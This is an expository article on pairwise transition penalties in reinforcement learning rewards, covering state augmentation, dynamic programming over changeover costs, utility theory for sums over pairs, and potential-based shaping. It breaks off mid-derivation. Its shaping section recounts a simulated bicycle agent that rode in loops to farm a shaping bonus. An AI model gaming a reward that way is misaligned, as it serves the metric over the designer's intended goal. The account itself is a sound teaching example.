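# Pairwise transition penalties and additive costs in reinforcement learning rewards

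## Rewards, returns and costs on consecutive pairs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or schedules a factory, learns to choose actions in sequence. The agent acts on an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Designers usually build the reward by adding up small terms, such as a bonus for finishing a job and small deductions for using electricity or moving abruptly. Many of these terms compare two consecutive moments, such as a machine's setting a minute ago and its setting now. A pairwise penalty is a deduction that depends on two consecutive states or two consecutive actions.

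The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. At step t, the environment is in state sₜ. The agent takes action aₜ and receives reward Rₜ₊₁, and the environment moves to state sₜ₊₁. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the Markov property, that only the current state and action matter, as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. This requirement matters for pairwise penalties because they depend on two consecutive steps.

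The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards along a sequence, with later rewards usually multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, while with γ close to 1 a reward many steps away counts almost as much as one now. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference with a drone that serves a dense cluster of users while its battery runs low. Hovering over them earns the most now, but leaving to recharge may earn more over the whole mission.

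The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. Because the return is a sum, it contains a smaller copy of itself, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, and values inherit this. For the best possible policy the result is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the best available combination of the immediate reward and the value of the next state.

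### Costs on one choice, on two states and on two actions

The simplest cost depends on a single choice. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, every stroke costs 1, whatever the player did before. *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) studies a controller that incurs a cost each time it inspects the system it controls, even if it then changes nothing.

A reward can also depend on the state where the step ends, and is then usually written R(s,a,s′), where s and s′ are the consecutive states. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a can-collecting robot searches an office on a low battery. If the battery lasts, the reward is the expected number of cans, r. If it dies, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The starting state and action are the same in both cases. Such rewards need no extra work in the Bellman equation, since one can average over the next state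 beforehand. If β is the probability that the battery lasts, the expected reward for searching is βr − 3(1 − β). Replacing R(s,a,s′) with this average does not change any policy's expected return.

A cost on consecutive actions, c(aₜ₋₁, aₜ), is harder to accommodate, because the earlier action appears nowhere in r(s,a). When the actions form a short list, the cost is a table. *Markov decision processes with observation costs* gives the general form: the agent pays an amount gᵢⱼ each time it changes from action i to action j, and gᵢᵢ = 0, so that carrying on is free. When the actions are quantities such as motor commands, a formula replaces the table. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, subtract λ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² from the reward at each step, the squared size of the change times a weight λ. (A pair term need not alter behaviour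 at all: terms built from potentials, which are numbers assigned to states, can cancel along the sequence.)

### A machine with three settings

Take a machine that can run in setting A, B or C. Keeping a setting is free, and changing it costs the following:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Switching from A to B carries a penalty of 1, switching from B to A carries a penalty of 3, and repeating a setting carries none. The total penalty is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 for the sequence A, A, B, B and 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 for A, B, A, B. An undiscounted sum of penalties on single settings would be the same for both sequences, since each contains two A's and two B's. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pairwise totals become 0.9 and 1 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 4.51.

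Factories have tables like this. Kröger, Buschermöhle and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario*, model a powder-coating line in which workers must clean the spray booth whenever the colour changes. Going from one yellow to another takes less cleaning than going from blue to yellow. *Optimizing Job Shop Scheduling in the Furniture Industry* (2024) gives a made-up table for a woodworking machine in which changing from setup 1 to setup 3 takes 7 units of time and changing back takes 6. Changing between setups 1 and 2 takes no time in either direction, so switching to a differently named setup does not always add time.

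### Storing the previous action

Suppose an order for setting A arrives and filling it earns 2. If the machine is already in A, it should fill the order and earn 2. If it is in B, changing to A costs 3, for a net reward of −1, so it should stay in B and skip the order for a reward of 0. If the two cases are equally likely, a policy that conditions on both the order and the installed setting averages 1.

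A policy that observes only the order must behave the same way in both cases. Running A returns 2 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Running B averages −0.5 and running C averages −1.5, so no random mixture of the three does better than always running A. Learning is also harder, because the same order and action return 2 on one occasion and −1 on another. The changeover cost looks like noise in the reward, although the agent's previous choice determines it exactly.

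Over many steps, an agent without memory can do better by choosing its actions randomly, though randomness is a poor substitute for memory. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) constructs a POMDP (an MDP whose state the agent cannot fully observe) with three hidden states and two actions. The best rule that stays the same from step to step is to take one of the actions with probability of about 0.39, which beats taking either action every time. It is unclear how often randomness helps outside such constructed problems. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites several reports of the advantage, but also later experiments that cast doubt on how general it is.

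The cure is to write the previous action into the state. Define the augmented state as the pair (sₜ, aₜ₋₁). The reward becomes

r(sₜ, aₜ) − c(aₜ₋₁, aₜ),

which depends only on the current augmented state and the current action, as the MDP requires. The next augmented state contains aₜ, which the agent has just chosen, so the transitions are Markov as well. The price is a larger state space, since the number of states gets multiplied by the number of actions. A machine with three possible orders and three settings has nine augmented states.

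*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* relies on the general version of this trick, which treats any policy with finite memory as a memoryless policy on a suitably augmented state. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, apply their theory of learning to bandits with switching costs, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and pays to move between them. The problem needs a state only because of this fee, and that state is the machine the gambler played last. Penalties that span more than two actions need a longer memory, so Ahmed and colleagues store the last three actions.

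The state has to store the right information, though. In an exercise from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), an agent chooses the force F that pushes an object with position x and velocity v. Position alone is not Markov, because the next position also depends on the velocity. Adding the previous position helps only partly. The difference between the two positions approximates the velocity during the last step, but the last force has changed the velocity since. If the state also includes that force and the agent knows the object's mass, the agent can calculate the current velocity exactly.

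In the factory scheduling work, the state includes the information needed to determine the transition cost. In the coating line of Kröger and colleagues, the state includes the current colour in each of the two booths, coded as four binary digits. An empty booth is coded as all zeros, which covers the first step, when there is no previous colour. In *Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?*, Müller, Grumbach and Sabatelli (2024) schedule a household-appliance line with eight types of pre-product and subtract a setup cost q(τ,τ′) for switching from type τ to type τ′. They include the last type produced in the state so that the agent can learn these costs.

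*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) examined one such scheduler and found that the trained agent does use the stored item. Having just made a product raised the probability that the agent would make it again, which saves a setup. When another product became urgent enough, the agent switched despite the setup cost. This evidence comes from a single scheduler, but it matches the behavior a changeover penalty should produce in an agent that can see what it did last.

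### Finding the best sequence one pair at a time

If the machine paid changeover costs and earned nothing, it would never change. So let orders arrive over four steps for A, B, A and C, let each filled order earn 2, and let the machine start with a step in A. The agent knows the orders in advance and there is no discounting. Write Vₜ(p) for the most the machine can still collect from step t onwards when its previous setting was p, and uₜ(x) for what setting x earns at step t. The Bellman equation becomes

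Vₜ(p) = max over x of [ uₜ(x) − c(p,x) + γVₜ₊₁(x) ].

Dynamic programming solves this problem backwards from the last step. At step 4, a machine coming from A should change to C, which earns 2 and costs 1, for a net of 1. A machine coming from B can get at most 0, and one coming from C earns 2 at no cost. The calculation for step 3 needs only these three net values from step 4.

| Previous setting | Best total from step 3 on | Best total from step 4 on |
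|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

At step 2 the machine is in A and the order is for B. Filling it earns 2 − 1 = 1 and leaves the machine in B, after which the remaining steps are worth nothing. Staying in A earns nothing now and 3 later. The best run is therefore A, A, A, C, with a total of 5 including the first order. An agent that looks only at the next reward fills the B order, gets stuck and ends with 3, because it counts the penalty of 1 for moving to B but not the penalty for leaving it again.

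The discount factor determines how much that later cost affects the decision. At step 2, staying in A is worth 2γ + γ² and changing to B is worth 1, so staying is better only when γ exceeds √2 − 1, about 0.41. Two machines with the same changeover table can therefore behave differently if their discount factors differ.

The advantage of dynamic programming over listing every sequence grows quickly with length. With three possible settings, a sequence of ten has nine junctions, each with nine possible ordered pairs, counting those that repeat a setting. Dynamic programming evaluates each pair once at each junction, for a total of 81 evaluations, while listing every sequence means evaluating 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. For a sequence of twenty, the counts are 171 pairs and about 3.5 billion sequences. In general, n settings over T steps need (T − 1)n² pair evaluations instead of nᵀ sequence evaluations.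 This works because, once an intermediate setting is fixed, the costs before it and the costs after it don't depend on each other.

Computing values in a table works only while the state stays small. At their standard batch size, Müller and colleagues plan about 300 batches a week, so eight product types allow 8³⁰⁰ sequences, or roughly 10²⁷¹. If the reward consisted only of a payoff per batch and a changeover cost, 299 × 64 = 19,136 pair evaluations would be enough to find the best sequence. But the plant also has a buffer that fills and empties, and demand that differs by product and hour. The state has to include all of this, which makes a table with an entry for every combination impractical. Müller and colleagues therefore train an agent that approximates the values from experience in a simulation of the plant.

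Approximate lookahead can still be useful. Kröger and colleagues compared two agents trained on their simulated coating line with simple dispatching rules, including one that picks products to keep the next setup short. Averaged over all levels of demand, that rule produced a setup time of 67.1 when it acted at once. Waiting until thirty products had piled up reduced the setup time to 40.2, but the rule then missed due dates by about five times as much. The better agent, trained with proximal policy optimisation, reached 31.7 and kept closer to the due dates than either version of the rule. Planning colour sequences does not explain the whole gap, since the agent also had access to the due dates and could choose when to wait. The comparison did not include an exact optimum or the human controllers who supervise real lines.

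### Charging by the step or by the sequence

The changeover table is a step-level penalty, which the agent computes and incurs at each step. In language models, a step is one token (a word or piece of a word). A sequence-level penalty depends on the whole sequence and is applied once. Suppose the machine's owner pays a service fee of 4 at the end of any run with more than two changes. The run A, B, A, B incurs the fee and A, A, B, B does not. A single pair of settings is not enough to determine whether the fee is due. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the general class of decision processes that covers such fees, in which the reward at each step may depend on every observation and action up to that point.

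The timing of a charge is separate from what the charge depends on. The owner could add up the changeover costs and send one bill at the end. For A, B, A, B the bill is 5, and without discounting the return is the same as if the machine had paid at each change. With γ = 0.9 and the bill due at the last change, the discounted cost is 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, compared with 4.51 when the machine pays at each change, so late billing lowers the cost of changes slightly. It also makes learning harder, because the agent can't tell from a single bill of 5 that the step from B back to A caused 3 of it, and has to find this out by comparing many runs. Working out how much each choice contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

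Idle time on the assembly stations that Müller and colleagues studied appears only some time after the scheduling mistake that causes it, so they replaced it in the reward with a penalty at every step for how urgently each product was needed. This made learning easier, but the total penalty now grew with the number of steps. Cutting the batch size from 50 to 10 gives five times as many steps in a week, so the urgency penalties would have added up to about five times as much for the same behaviour. They therefore scaled those penalties down in proportion to the batch size. They left the setup costs unchanged because the same schedule contains the same number of changeovers whatever the batch size.

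## When a preference over sequences can be written as a sum over pairs

Dynamic programming found the machine's best run quickly because the machine's return is a sum over neighbouring settings. Designers often begin with something vaguer, a sense that some runs are better than others, and a table of pair costs may or may not be able to reproduce it. Economists and decision theorists have worked on this problem since the 1950s. They describe a preference by a utility function u, which assigns a number to every sequence so that a better sequence gets a higher number. The problem is then to find out when u has the form

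u(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = f₂(x₁,x₂) + f₃(x₂,x₃) + …

where xₜ is the item at step t and each fₜ is a table or formula for one junction.

### Sums over single items

In a stricter form, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …, each item's contribution depends only on the item and its position. The economist Gérard Debreu worked out which preferences have this form. His central condition is separability, which *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) defines for any group of positions. If two sequences differ only within the group, the preference between them must not depend on the items they share. Separability is enough when the items vary continuously and at least three positions matter. For the case of only two positions, *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) adds the hexagon condition, which requires that if certain pairs of combinations are equally good, another pair must be too.

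A preference that depends on changes between periods may not be expressible as a sum over single periods. Gilboa (1989), in *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions*, considers four periods, each with a high payoff H or a low payoff L, and a person who dislikes changes in level. This person ranks H,H,L,L and L,L,H,H, which change once, above H,L,H,L and L,H,L,H, which change three times. Suppose a sum could represent this ranking, with fₜ giving the value of the payoff in period t. H,H,L,L is ranked above L,H,L,H, and the two have the same middle payoffs, so f₁(H) + f₄(L) must exceed f₁(L) + f₄(H). But L,L,H,H is ranked above H,L,H,L, which also has the same middle payoffs, and this requires the opposite inequality, so no such sum exists.

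Gilboa therefore requires separability only for a stretch of time whose neighbouring periods are the same in all the sequences being compared. A substitution inside the stretch then has the same effect on the amount of change in each sequence. Together with his other axioms, this condition yields a weighted sum of the periods' utilities plus a term δₜ|uₜ − uₜ₋₁| for each pair of consecutive periods, where uₜ is the utility of period t and a negative δₜ expresses dislike of change.

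That is a narrow kind of sum over pairs. The absolute value penalizes a rise as much as a fall of the same size at the same step, whereas the machine's penalty is 1 for going from A to B and 3 for going back. Gilboa also assumes that raising the payoff in one period never makes the whole sequence worse. This limits the penalties, because a period's weight must be at least the sum of the absolute values of δ at its two junctions.

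### Gambles that contain the same pairs

Fishburn (1965) gave a more general answer in *Markovian Dependence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. He took the idea of Markovian dependence from probability theory and defined it for preferences using gambles over sequences. A person's preferences have Markovian dependence if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each pair of neighbouring items the same probability at each position, even if the gambles combine those pairs into different sequences.

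Suppose one gamble gives the machine an equal chance of the run A,B,A or C,B,C, and another gives it an equal chance of A,B,C or C,B,A. In both gambles, the first change is equally likely to be A to B or C to B, and the second is equally likely to be B to A or B to C. The runs in the first gamble cost 4 and 4, and those in the second cost 3 and 5, so both gambles average 4. An owner who particularly disliked returning to the starting setting would prefer the second gamble, but no table of pair costs could express that preference.

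*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) gives Fishburn's theorem for any collection of overlapping groups of items. A utility is a sum of terms over those groups if and only if any two gambles with the same probabilities on every group are equally good. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) shows that each such decomposition corresponds to a single condition of this kind. Neighbouring pairs are the special case in which each group contains two consecutive items.

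People may find it hard to say whether they satisfy the condition. Bell (1975), in *A Utility Function for Time Streams Having Inter Period Dependencies*, reports on a study of a forest pest problem, in which a decision maker had to judge streams of lumber profit, employment and recreation over many years. His view of employment clearly depended on the neighbouring years. Given last year's level, he avoided risks when employment was above it and sought them when it was below. Yet he and the analysts did not find Fishburn's condition "sufficiently intuitively meaningful" to use. (Bell also paraphrases it too strongly, as if indifference always meant matching pairs. Two gambles with different pairs can be equally good by coincidence.)

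The decision maker could make a simpler statement, that his attitude to risk in a given year did not depend on the other years once he knew the levels in the neighbouring ones. Bell based a weaker condition on statements like this. When the present is fixed, attitudes to risk over the past must not depend on the future, and vice versa. The resulting utility is either a sum over pairs or a form that includes products, in which a different future can scale the gain from changing the past but cannot turn it into a loss. A stream of T periods still needs only T − 1 functions of two periods each, plus a constant for the products.

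### The swap test

Fishburn's condition for three items comes down to one equation. Let the sequence be x, z, y, where z is the item in the middle, and let x′ and y′ be an alternative past and an alternative future. One gamble gives x,z,y or x′,z,y′ with equal chances, and the other gives x,z,y′ or x′,z,y. They contain the same pairs, so their expected utilities must be equal. Rearranging gives the swap test:

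u(x,z,y) − u(x′,z,y) = u(x,z,y′) − u(x′,z,y′)

A score for three-item sequences (x, z, y) can be written as a sum over adjacent pairs only if, with z fixed, the gain from replacing x′ with x is the same for every y. Any sum f(x,z) + g(z,y) meets this condition because g(z,y) appears in both scores and cancels, so the gain is f(x,z) − f(x′,z).

Conversely, any utility that passes is a sum over pairs, and one can write the terms down. Pick a reference past x₀ and a reference future y₀, and set

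f(x,z) = u(x,z,y₀)

g(z,y) = u(x₀,z,y) − u(x₀,z,y₀).

The swap test guarantees that f + g equals u. The argument doesn't require continuity, so it works for a machine with three settings as well as for a motor with a continuous range of speeds. For a longer sequence, we apply the test at every inner position, treating everything before it as the past and everything after it as the future. Splitting off the last pair each time then gives the full sum.

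The swap test is demanding. Three settings over three steps give 27 sequences, whose utilities could be any 27 numbers. The test imposes 12 independent equations on them, so only 15 can be chosen freely. Over ten steps, 57 numbers determine the utilities of all 59,049 sequences if they pass the test. The nine tables for the nine junctions have 81 entries, some of which are redundant because adding any number that depends only on z to f and subtracting it from g leaves the total unchanged. As *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* points out, the same utility therefore splits into terms in infinitely many ways, so a single entry in a table means little by itself.

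Suppose a household dislikes eating the same dinner two days running and counts each repeat as a loss of 1. Monday's and Tuesday's dinners are both soup. If Wednesday's is soup too, changing Monday's to pasta raises the utility from −2 to −1. If Wednesday's is pasta, the same change raises it from −1 to 0. The gain is 1 either way, so it doesn't depend on Wednesday's dinner, as a sum over pairs requires. A household that considers the week equally spoilt by one repeat or by several would not meet this requirement, because the change would gain nothing if Wednesday's dinner were soup and 1 if it were pasta.

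Economists wanted pair terms to model habits. *Random Utility, Repeated Choice, and Consumption Dependence* describes habit formation as consumption of a good today raising its relative utility tomorrow, an idea it traces to work on addiction by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. A simple version gives today's consumption cₜ the utility v(cₜ − hcₜ₋₁), where h is the share of yesterday's consumption that the person takes for granted. With today's consumption fixed, yesterday's and tomorrow's do not interact, so the sum over days passes the swap test. If a habit builds up over weeks, yesterday's consumption is not enough to predict the habit's strength, so the state has to include it.

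### Rankings without sizes

The swap test compares the sizes of gains, so it needs utilities that carry more information than a ranking. Choices between gambles provide such utilities. If we know only which sequences are preferred to which, any relabelling of the utilities that preserves their order fits equally well, and a utility that fails the test might pass after relabelling. *Conditionally Additive Utility Representations* (Qin and Rommeswinkel, 2017) gives the conditions under which some relabelling makes the utility a sum over pairs. One motivation for the paper was consumption that depends on the previous period.

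Qin and Rommeswinkel's theorem assumes that the ranking is continuous, so that small enough changes to two sequences cannot reverse a strict preference between them. The possible values of each item must form a connected space, without gaps, such as an interval of speeds. The space must also be separable in the topological sense, as an interval is, which is unrelated to Debreu's separability. Under these assumptions, a ranking can be written as Σfₜ(xₜ₋₁,xₜ) with continuous terms exactly when the past and the future are independent given each inner item, both matter, and the ranking satisfies what they call the generalised Reidemeister condition.

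Independence means that, with the present fixed, the ranking of two pasts does not depend on the future, and the ranking of two futures does not depend on the past. This is weaker than the swap test because the gain from a better past can vary with the future, as long as it remains a gain.

The remaining requirement is the generalised Reidemeister condition. A layer is the set of all combinations of past and future that share a given middle item. The condition compares the four combinations of two pasts and two futures on one layer with four formed the same way on another. If three of them are exactly as good as their counterparts, the fourth must be too. A sum over pairs always satisfies this, because on any layer the utility of the fourth combination equals the sum of the utilities of the two that share its past or its future, minus the utility of the one that shares neither.

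The utility (x + y)ᶻ, with z equal to 1 or 2 and x and y at least 0, shows what can go wrong. On the layer z = 1 it is x + y. On the layer z = 2 it is (x + y)², which ranks combinations in the same order as x + y. Each layer therefore has a sum of its own, but the two don't fit together:

| Layer | Pasts x | Futures y | Utilities of the four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1, 4, 4, 7 |
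| z = 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1, 4, 4, 9 |

Three combinations tie across the layers, but the fourth does not. Taking square roots would fix the second layer but break the first, and any relabelling has to apply to both.

Qin and Rommeswinkel use a different example, (f(x) + g(y))h(z), and mistakenly claim that it has a sum on each layer but no sum over pairs. It multiplies out to f(x)h(z) + g(y)h(z), which is a sum over pairs and passes the swap test as it stands. The mistake does not affect the theorem, and (x + y)ᶻ shows that the condition is still necessary. The abstract of the published version, *Quasi-separable preferences* (Qin and Rommeswinkel, 2024), stresses that utilities must be comparable across different values of z, which the condition ensures.

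A machine with settings A, B and C falls outside the theorem, because a list of three settings is all gaps. Qin and Rommeswinkel show that the middle item may come from a finite list, provided that the utilities on different layers overlap, but their past and future still vary continuously. On finite lists, independence can hold without any sum existing. *Notes on Separability of Preferences* (2023), a set of draft notes, takes an example from a 1970 book by Fishburn, in which the utility of two items is xy + xʸ. Read it as a single layer with the middle item fixed:

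| | y = 1 | y = 3 | y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| x = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

In the table, utility increases with x for any fixed y and with y for any fixed x, but no sum a(x) + b(y) produces the same ranking. Such a sum would need a(1) + b(3) = a(2) + b(1), because both pairs have utility 4, and a(2) + b(5) > a(3) + b(3), because 42 is greater than 36. Adding these and cancelling common terms gives a(1) + b(5) > a(3) + b(1). But the table gives (1, 5) and (3, 1) the same utility, 6, so these two sums would have to be equal.

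Finite lists therefore need a family of such checks, called cancellation conditions. A preference can be written as a sum over pairs only if no list of comparisons, at least one of them strict, has the same pairs at the same junctions equally often on its better sides as on its worse sides. The number of possible lists grows quickly. For sums over single items, when every item is a yes-or-no choice, *Notes on Separability of Preferences* cites a result that independence alone is sufficient for up to four items, and a counterexample with five.

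A designer who writes rewards as numbers rarely has to check the cancellation conditions. An agent that maximises expected return treats those numbers as utilities for gambles, so relabelling them can change which policy is best, and the swap test applies to them directly. The cancellation conditions matter when the only information is a ranking, such as when people say which of two runs they prefer.

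### Axioms behind summed rewards

In an MDP the items are states and actions, and the environment determines which state can follow which, so not every combination is possible. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the older theorems do not carry over directly because they assume items can be combined freely. They start from gambles over trajectories, where a trajectory is a chain of transitions (s,a,s′), and adopt the four standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A person must be able to compare any two gambles, and their preferences must not be circular. If one option ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as it (continuity). Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must not change which is preferred (independence, in a different sense from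 the one above).

Under these axioms, every trajectory has a utility, and a gamble's value is its expected utility. Every such preference can then be written, in a trivial sense, as a sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) define a step's reward as the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. These rewards add up to the right total for any utility, but computing them can require the entire past. The further axioms concern how much of the past each term needs.

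Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first add memorylessness: once two trajectories have reached the same state, the preference between possible futures must not depend on how they got there. An owner who wants setting B next if the last order was late, and setting C next if it was on time, violates this axiom unless the state records whether the order was late. One might have expected memorylessness to produce summed rewards, but it yields something more general,

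u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where t·τ is the transition t followed by the trajectory τ, r(t) is a reward, and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies everything afterwards.

Suppose one transition leaves the plant running at half scale, which halves all later earnings and costs. The best plan from then on is the same as at full scale, so the preference is memoryless, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that a policy that depends only on the current state can then be optimal. Dynamic programming still works, with the multiplier in place of a discount. But the preference fails the swap test, because staying at full scale gains 5 if the future would be worth 10 and only 1 if it would be worth 2.

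Strengthening memorylessness into an axiom called additivity removes the multiplier. Under additivity, replacing the trajectory that leads to a state must not change a comparison between two gambles, even when the futures from that state are only part of each gamble and the other parts differ. The proof that m(t) must then equal 1 compares two coin flips. The first gives t followed by τ on heads and nothing on tails. The second gives t alone on heads and τ alone on tails. Without t, each is an even chance of τ or nothing, so they are equally good, and by the axiom they must stay equally good when t is put in front of the heads outcome in each. Then r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1 unless u(τ) = 0. For the half-scale plant, the first flip is clearly worse because τ comes after the reduction.

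Additivity implies the swap test with the state in the middle. It also requires the same reward function at every step, whereas the terms fₜ in a sum over pairs may change from one junction to the next. If these terms change, a designer can include the time in the state. The reward r(s,a,s′) can contain any cost on two consecutive states and, with the augmented state, any cost on two consecutive actions.

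Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh themselves call additivity "somewhat difficult to interpret", which is a drawback in an axiom meant to be checked against somebody's wishes. They suggest checking instead for one of its consequences, that if some parts of a trajectory are fixed, one can optimise each remaining part separately and ignore the fixed ones. This is easier to judge for a given task, but a preference can satisfy it and still violate additivity, whereas the swap test is exact.

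### Discounting, and goals that no reward expresses

Bowling and colleagues wanted an axiom that also covers discounting. Their target was the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that one can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, says that putting a transition t in front of two futures A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. They express strength through gambles:

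1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ~ 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A

Here γ means γ(t), the fractions are probabilities and ~ means "equally good". With γ = 1, both sides are coin flips, and the person must not care which of the two futures t delays, even if one is far better than the other. This axiom and the four standard ones all hold exactly when u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. Bowling and colleagues prove that setting γ = 1 everywhere gives additivity, and that allowing γ to be any nonnegative number gives memorylessness.

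Their result therefore covers more than sums over pairs. If γ(t) depends on the transition, an early choice can change the weight of later rewards, and the swap test fails as it did for the half-scale plant. A constant γ passes the test as long as the pasts being compared have the same length, because each term's weight then depends only on its position. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to this case by requiring a single discount for all transitions.

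The axiom excludes a kind of goal that David Abel and colleagues used in 2021 to show the limits of rewards. An agent passes through two states that offer the same two actions, and the designer will accept any policy that takes different actions in the two. After action 1 the agent should take action 2, and after action 2 it should take action 1. Since γ(t) is never negative, an earlier transition can weaken the preference between two futures but cannot reverse it. No reward on single steps can therefore express this goal, even though a bonus for changing actions is about the simplest pair preference there is. Abel and colleagues showed in a later paper that a richer state solves the problem. If the agent observes its previous action, a reward of 1 for any action that differs from it expresses the goal.

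Risk aversion is harder to accommodate. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It tries to maximize its average total reward minus a penalty weight times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better when the penalty weight exceeds 2. The best choice then depends on the first reward, and Bowling and colleagues reply that the designer can add that reward to the state.

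That reply holds for the best policy but not for the whole preference, because a variance penalty also violates independence. If the penalty has a weight of 3, a guaranteed return of 2 scores higher than a guaranteed return of 1. But an even chance of 2 or 0 scores 1 − 3 = −2, while an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so mixing both options equally with a return of 0 reverses their order. No reward function can reproduce that ranking by its expected sum, however much information the state includes.

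Constraints cause similar trouble. Suppose an agent must maximise its expected earnings while keeping its expected safety score at or above zero. A profitable plan that breaks the limit ranks below a modest plan that respects it. But if each plan is mixed half and half with a very safe one, both mixtures may respect the limit, and the mixture containing the profitable plan then ranks higher. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such objectives do not always count as goals in their sense. This defines what their theorem covers, but it gives a designer no reason to give up a hard limit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the continuity axiom, keeps the others and, with a constant γ, obtains rewards that are lists of numbers. The agent compares the totals of the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Safety can then take absolute priority over changeover costs while each total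 remains a discounted sum.

Another way to handle history is to build memory into the axioms. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds a variable that a fixed rule updates after each step, and states preferences over plans together with the variable's current value. If two plans begin with the same consumption and one is at least as good as the other after every possible next state, that plan must also be at least as good now. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that a reward exists as its first axiom, rather than deriving one from anything simpler.

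Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat disagreements like these as choices between languages. A reward is syntax, a set of numbers with rules for combining them, and its meaning is the preference it expresses. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, since rescaling the rewards can leave the preference unchanged. In their reading, Bowling and colleagues made two semantic choices before introducing the axioms. They treated goals as preferences over histories, and they counted one policy as better than another if, from some point on, its histories are always preferable. Abel and Ho consider this approach natural but optional. They cite goals such as keeping a total within a given range, which require the agent to keep a running total in its state.

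Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also observe that rewards on single steps have succeeded more because algorithms can handle them easily than because of what they can express. They note that the limits on expression hardly matter if the designer already knows the right action in every state. A reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other then makes the desired policy optimal, whatever axioms the designer's wider preferences violate. The axioms matter when the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that an agent goes through while learning.

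## Potential-based shaping: pair terms that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it an extra reward for progress along the way. An extra reward of this kind, called a shaping reward, is meant to speed up learning without changing the task. This one changed the task, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*).

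Suppose the agent earns 1 for every metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for every metre it moves away. A lap of a circle 20 metres across then earns about 20, and the agent never has to reach the goal. This reward is the sum of half the progress made, with lost ground counted as negative, and half the size of the change in distance. A metre gained earns ½ + ½ = 1, and a metre lost earns −½ + ½ = 0. Over a lap the progress part cancels, but the other part keeps growing because it rewards moving away from the goal as much as moving closer.

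Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds to the reward for each step from s to s′ the term

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal, so that moving a metre away subtracts about as much reward as moving a metre closer adds. Like a pairwise penalty, F depends on two consecutive states. But under conditions given below, adding F to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever values the designer picks for Φ.

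### Why the terms cancel

Along a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

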